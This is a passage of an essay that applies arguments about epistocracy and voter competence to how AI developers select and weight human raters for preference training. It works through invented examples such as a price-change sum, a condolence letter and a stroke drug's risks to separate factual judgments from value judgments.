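Selecting raters for numeracy can make the pool slightly worse even if numeracy helps every rater. Suppose people who aren't numerate but have been seriously ill have a 70% chance of picking the medical answer that would serve a patient better. Being numerate adds 10 percentage points, and never having had a serious illness takes away 20, because healthy people don't realize how hard it is to follow a dense answer when frightened. If 80% of those who pass a numeracy test have always been healthy, compared with 20% of those who fail,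 then those who pass will be right 64% of the time and those who fail 66%.

Brennan notes in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals, that in US surveys of political knowledge white people tend to score higher than black people, the rich higher than the poor, and men higher than women. But in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* (2018) he argues that some versions of epistocracy escape the demographic objection, and that the case against the other versions relies on doubtful empirical assumptions. In particular, voters mostly don't vote out of self-interest, so giving more power to an advantaged group need not produce laws in its favour.

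Ingham and Wiens reply that the bias need not be selfish. Someone may learn a great deal about politics because she enjoys winning arguments, and then interpret everything in her own party's favour. The simulated oracle corrects only for traits that the survey records, and love of argument is unlikely to be among them. They do think that a lottery avoids the problem if it picks citizens at random, trains all of them and lets all of them vote. Brennan's version adds an exam after the training, which again selects voters by competence.

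They conclude that nobody has a reason to expect knowledgeable voters to make better decisions. They don't conclude that equal voting works better, because ignorant voters may also share damaging traits. The objection therefore counters one argument for unequal weights but doesn't support equal weights.

### What changes when the voters are paid

The jury theorem applies to raters just as it does to voters, wherever an answer can be correct, and so does the worry about selection. In politics, as Ingham and Wiens point out, measuring who votes correctly means first deciding which party is best. A developer, however, can include pairs of answers with an undisputed winner and check whether raters who pass a test choose it more often. For factual questions, a developer can therefore test Estlund's suspicion instead of giving up on the idea that more competent raters should count for more.

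Their own exception for experts also applies to raters who check sums. A panel of engineers may be richer and more male than the public, but the imbalance does no harm if wealth and sex don't affect which bridge design an engineer picks as the stronger.

Arguments about what voters are owed apply poorly to raters. A citizen has to obey the laws whether or not she can vote, but a rater is no more subject to the chatbot than anyone else. A developer who turns her away denies her paid work, which may be unfair in other ways, but does not deprive her of a say she was entitled to. Mill's hope that voting would educate people has little bearing on someone who makes 60 comparisons in an afternoon.

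If anyone is owed equal standing, the people who use the chatbot or live with its effects are. Giving every rater the same weight does not ensure this. If 80% of raters are graduates, equal weights give graduates 80% of the influence, whatever their share of users. Giving users equal standing may therefore require weighting some raters more than others.

Raters also answer to the company that pays them, and users can't vote them out as voters can elected politicians. Landa and Pevnick's *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020) argues that well-designed elections already produce rule by an especially competent group, partly through whom they select and partly through how they affect those in office. Hiring experts as raters gives a developer access to their knowledge, but it doesn't give the developer a parliament's right to settle disputes.

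On the other hand, a chatbot's style needs less justification than a law. People who dislike it can use another chatbot, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* suggests that a company has something like a property right in how its product talks. That argument weakens when the decisions greatly affect people who had no part in making them.

### A sum and a condolence letter

Suppose a user asks whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% is back where it started, and raters compare the answers "yes" and "no, it ends 4% lower." The second is right, since 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. One rater who does the multiplication should outweigh a thousand who don't, whether or not the raters resemble the public, and a program that does it could replace them all.

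The only difficulty with giving more competent raters more weight is that raters choose between whole answers. If the correct answer is curt and the wrong one is friendly, a rater who picks the wrong one may be judging tone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends collecting separate judgments of separate qualities, each from raters suited to judge it. The developer can then weight judgments of correctness by competence and leave judgments of tone unweighted.

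Now suppose a user wants to write to a colleague whose father has died, and the chatbot offers a formal letter and a warmer, more personal one. Calculation can't show which is better. The paper treats tone mainly as the designers' decision, with some room for evidence about what customers like. That seems right for the chatbot's own manner of speaking, but the company has a weak claim to decide the tone of a condolence letter, which goes out under the user's name to someone in mourning.

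Raters are more useful here as evidence about how such letters come across. If 60% of people in the colleague's community would prefer the warmer letter, the developer wants to know that figure, and a method that treats the majority preference as unanimous discards it. Numeracy is irrelevant here, but competence still matters, since some people know much better than others how the bereaved read these letters, often because they have received some.

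A developer can measure that skill without deciding which letter is better. It can ask raters to predict what share of recently bereaved people would prefer each letter, then ask a sample of bereaved people directly. It can then give more weight to predictions from the raters who came closest, but it should give no extra weight to those raters' own tastes. The user, who knows the colleague, should be able to overrule all the raters.

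### The risks of a treatment

The stroke drug example raises both kinds of question. The drug's effects are matters of fact, and so is the 50% answer's failure to mention the bleeding. How bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, and how much detail a worried person should get at once, are matters of value. An obvious proposal is to rely on competent raters for the facts and give everyone an equal say on the values. Numerate raters or doctors would check what the figures mean. A representative sample of people would then have the figures explained to them and choose between the answers, with one vote each.

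An invented case shows when this works. Half of the public misreads the percentages, and 80% of those people choose the 50% answer. If everyone understood the percentages, 60% would prefer the full answer. In one version, that share is the same among numerate and less numerate people. In the other, numerate people care more about detail, so 80% of them and 40% of the rest would prefer the full answer. The table shows the support each method would find for the full answer, compared with the true figure of 60%.

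| Whose choices count | Same values in both groups | Numerate people care more about detail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without an explanation | 40% | 50% |
| Only those who read the figures correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone, after an explanation that all of them understand | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone, after an explanation that helps half of those who misread | 50% | 55% |

Dividing the work gives the right result in both versions if the explanation succeeds. If it half succeeds, screening does better when the groups share values and much worse when they don't. A developer who doesn't know which version is true risks less by explaining the figures to everyone, since the worst error is then 10 points instead of 20.

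The second stage resembles the lottery that trains everyone and excludes no one, and it has the same weaknesses. If the developer drops raters who fail a comprehension question after the explanation, it is selecting raters again. It would do better to use the failures to improve the explanation. Ingham and Wiens also warn that the people who write the briefing may slip their own views into it. "Ten fewer strokes and 20 more bleeds per 1,000" is accurate. If no one is affected in both ways, "970 people in 1,000 notice no difference" is accurate too, but the two descriptions would probably not produce the same votes. Experts with different opinions about the drug should have to agree on the wording.

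Understanding a question also takes more than numeracy. A rater may understand the numbers but not know what life is like after a stroke. People who have had a stroke know more about what the numbers stand for, which is a reason to include them even when the question is partly factual. Less numerate people also have a kind of expertise, which bears on whether ordinary readers will understand an answer. That is a factual question, and a rater who converts percentages easily may judge it badly. A developer could test this by showing the answer to people with low numeracy scores and asking them how many people in 1,000 the drug would help.

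A deeper problem for the proposal is that raters judge for other people. Suppose a rater understands the figures and still chooses the 50% answer because she finds it reassuring. This may be her considered preference about what to read, but the user will see that answer without the explanation. She knows about the bleeding and is choosing an answer that leaves the user to decide without knowing about it.

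Mill exempted such cases from his scheme. He wrote that in a matter that concerns only one person, that person may follow her own opinion no matter how much wiser someone else is. The patient is the one who may have the stroke or the bleed, so neither a panel of doctors nor a majority of raters, even one in which every vote counts equally, should decide how she weighs those risks.

A vote should decide only how a chatbot presents the choice when it knows nothing about the person asking. The factual check should come first and remove any answer that would leave readers with a false idea of the benefit or unaware of a serious harm. This check also rests on a value judgment, that patients should be able to decide for themselves, and the developer should say so openly. The public sample would then choose only among accurate answers. Many of the people who liked the 50% answer wanted something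 short and calm, and an accurate answer can be both: "Out of 1,000 people, the drug prevents about 10 strokes over ten years and causes about 20 serious bleeds. Would you like to talk through what that means for you?"
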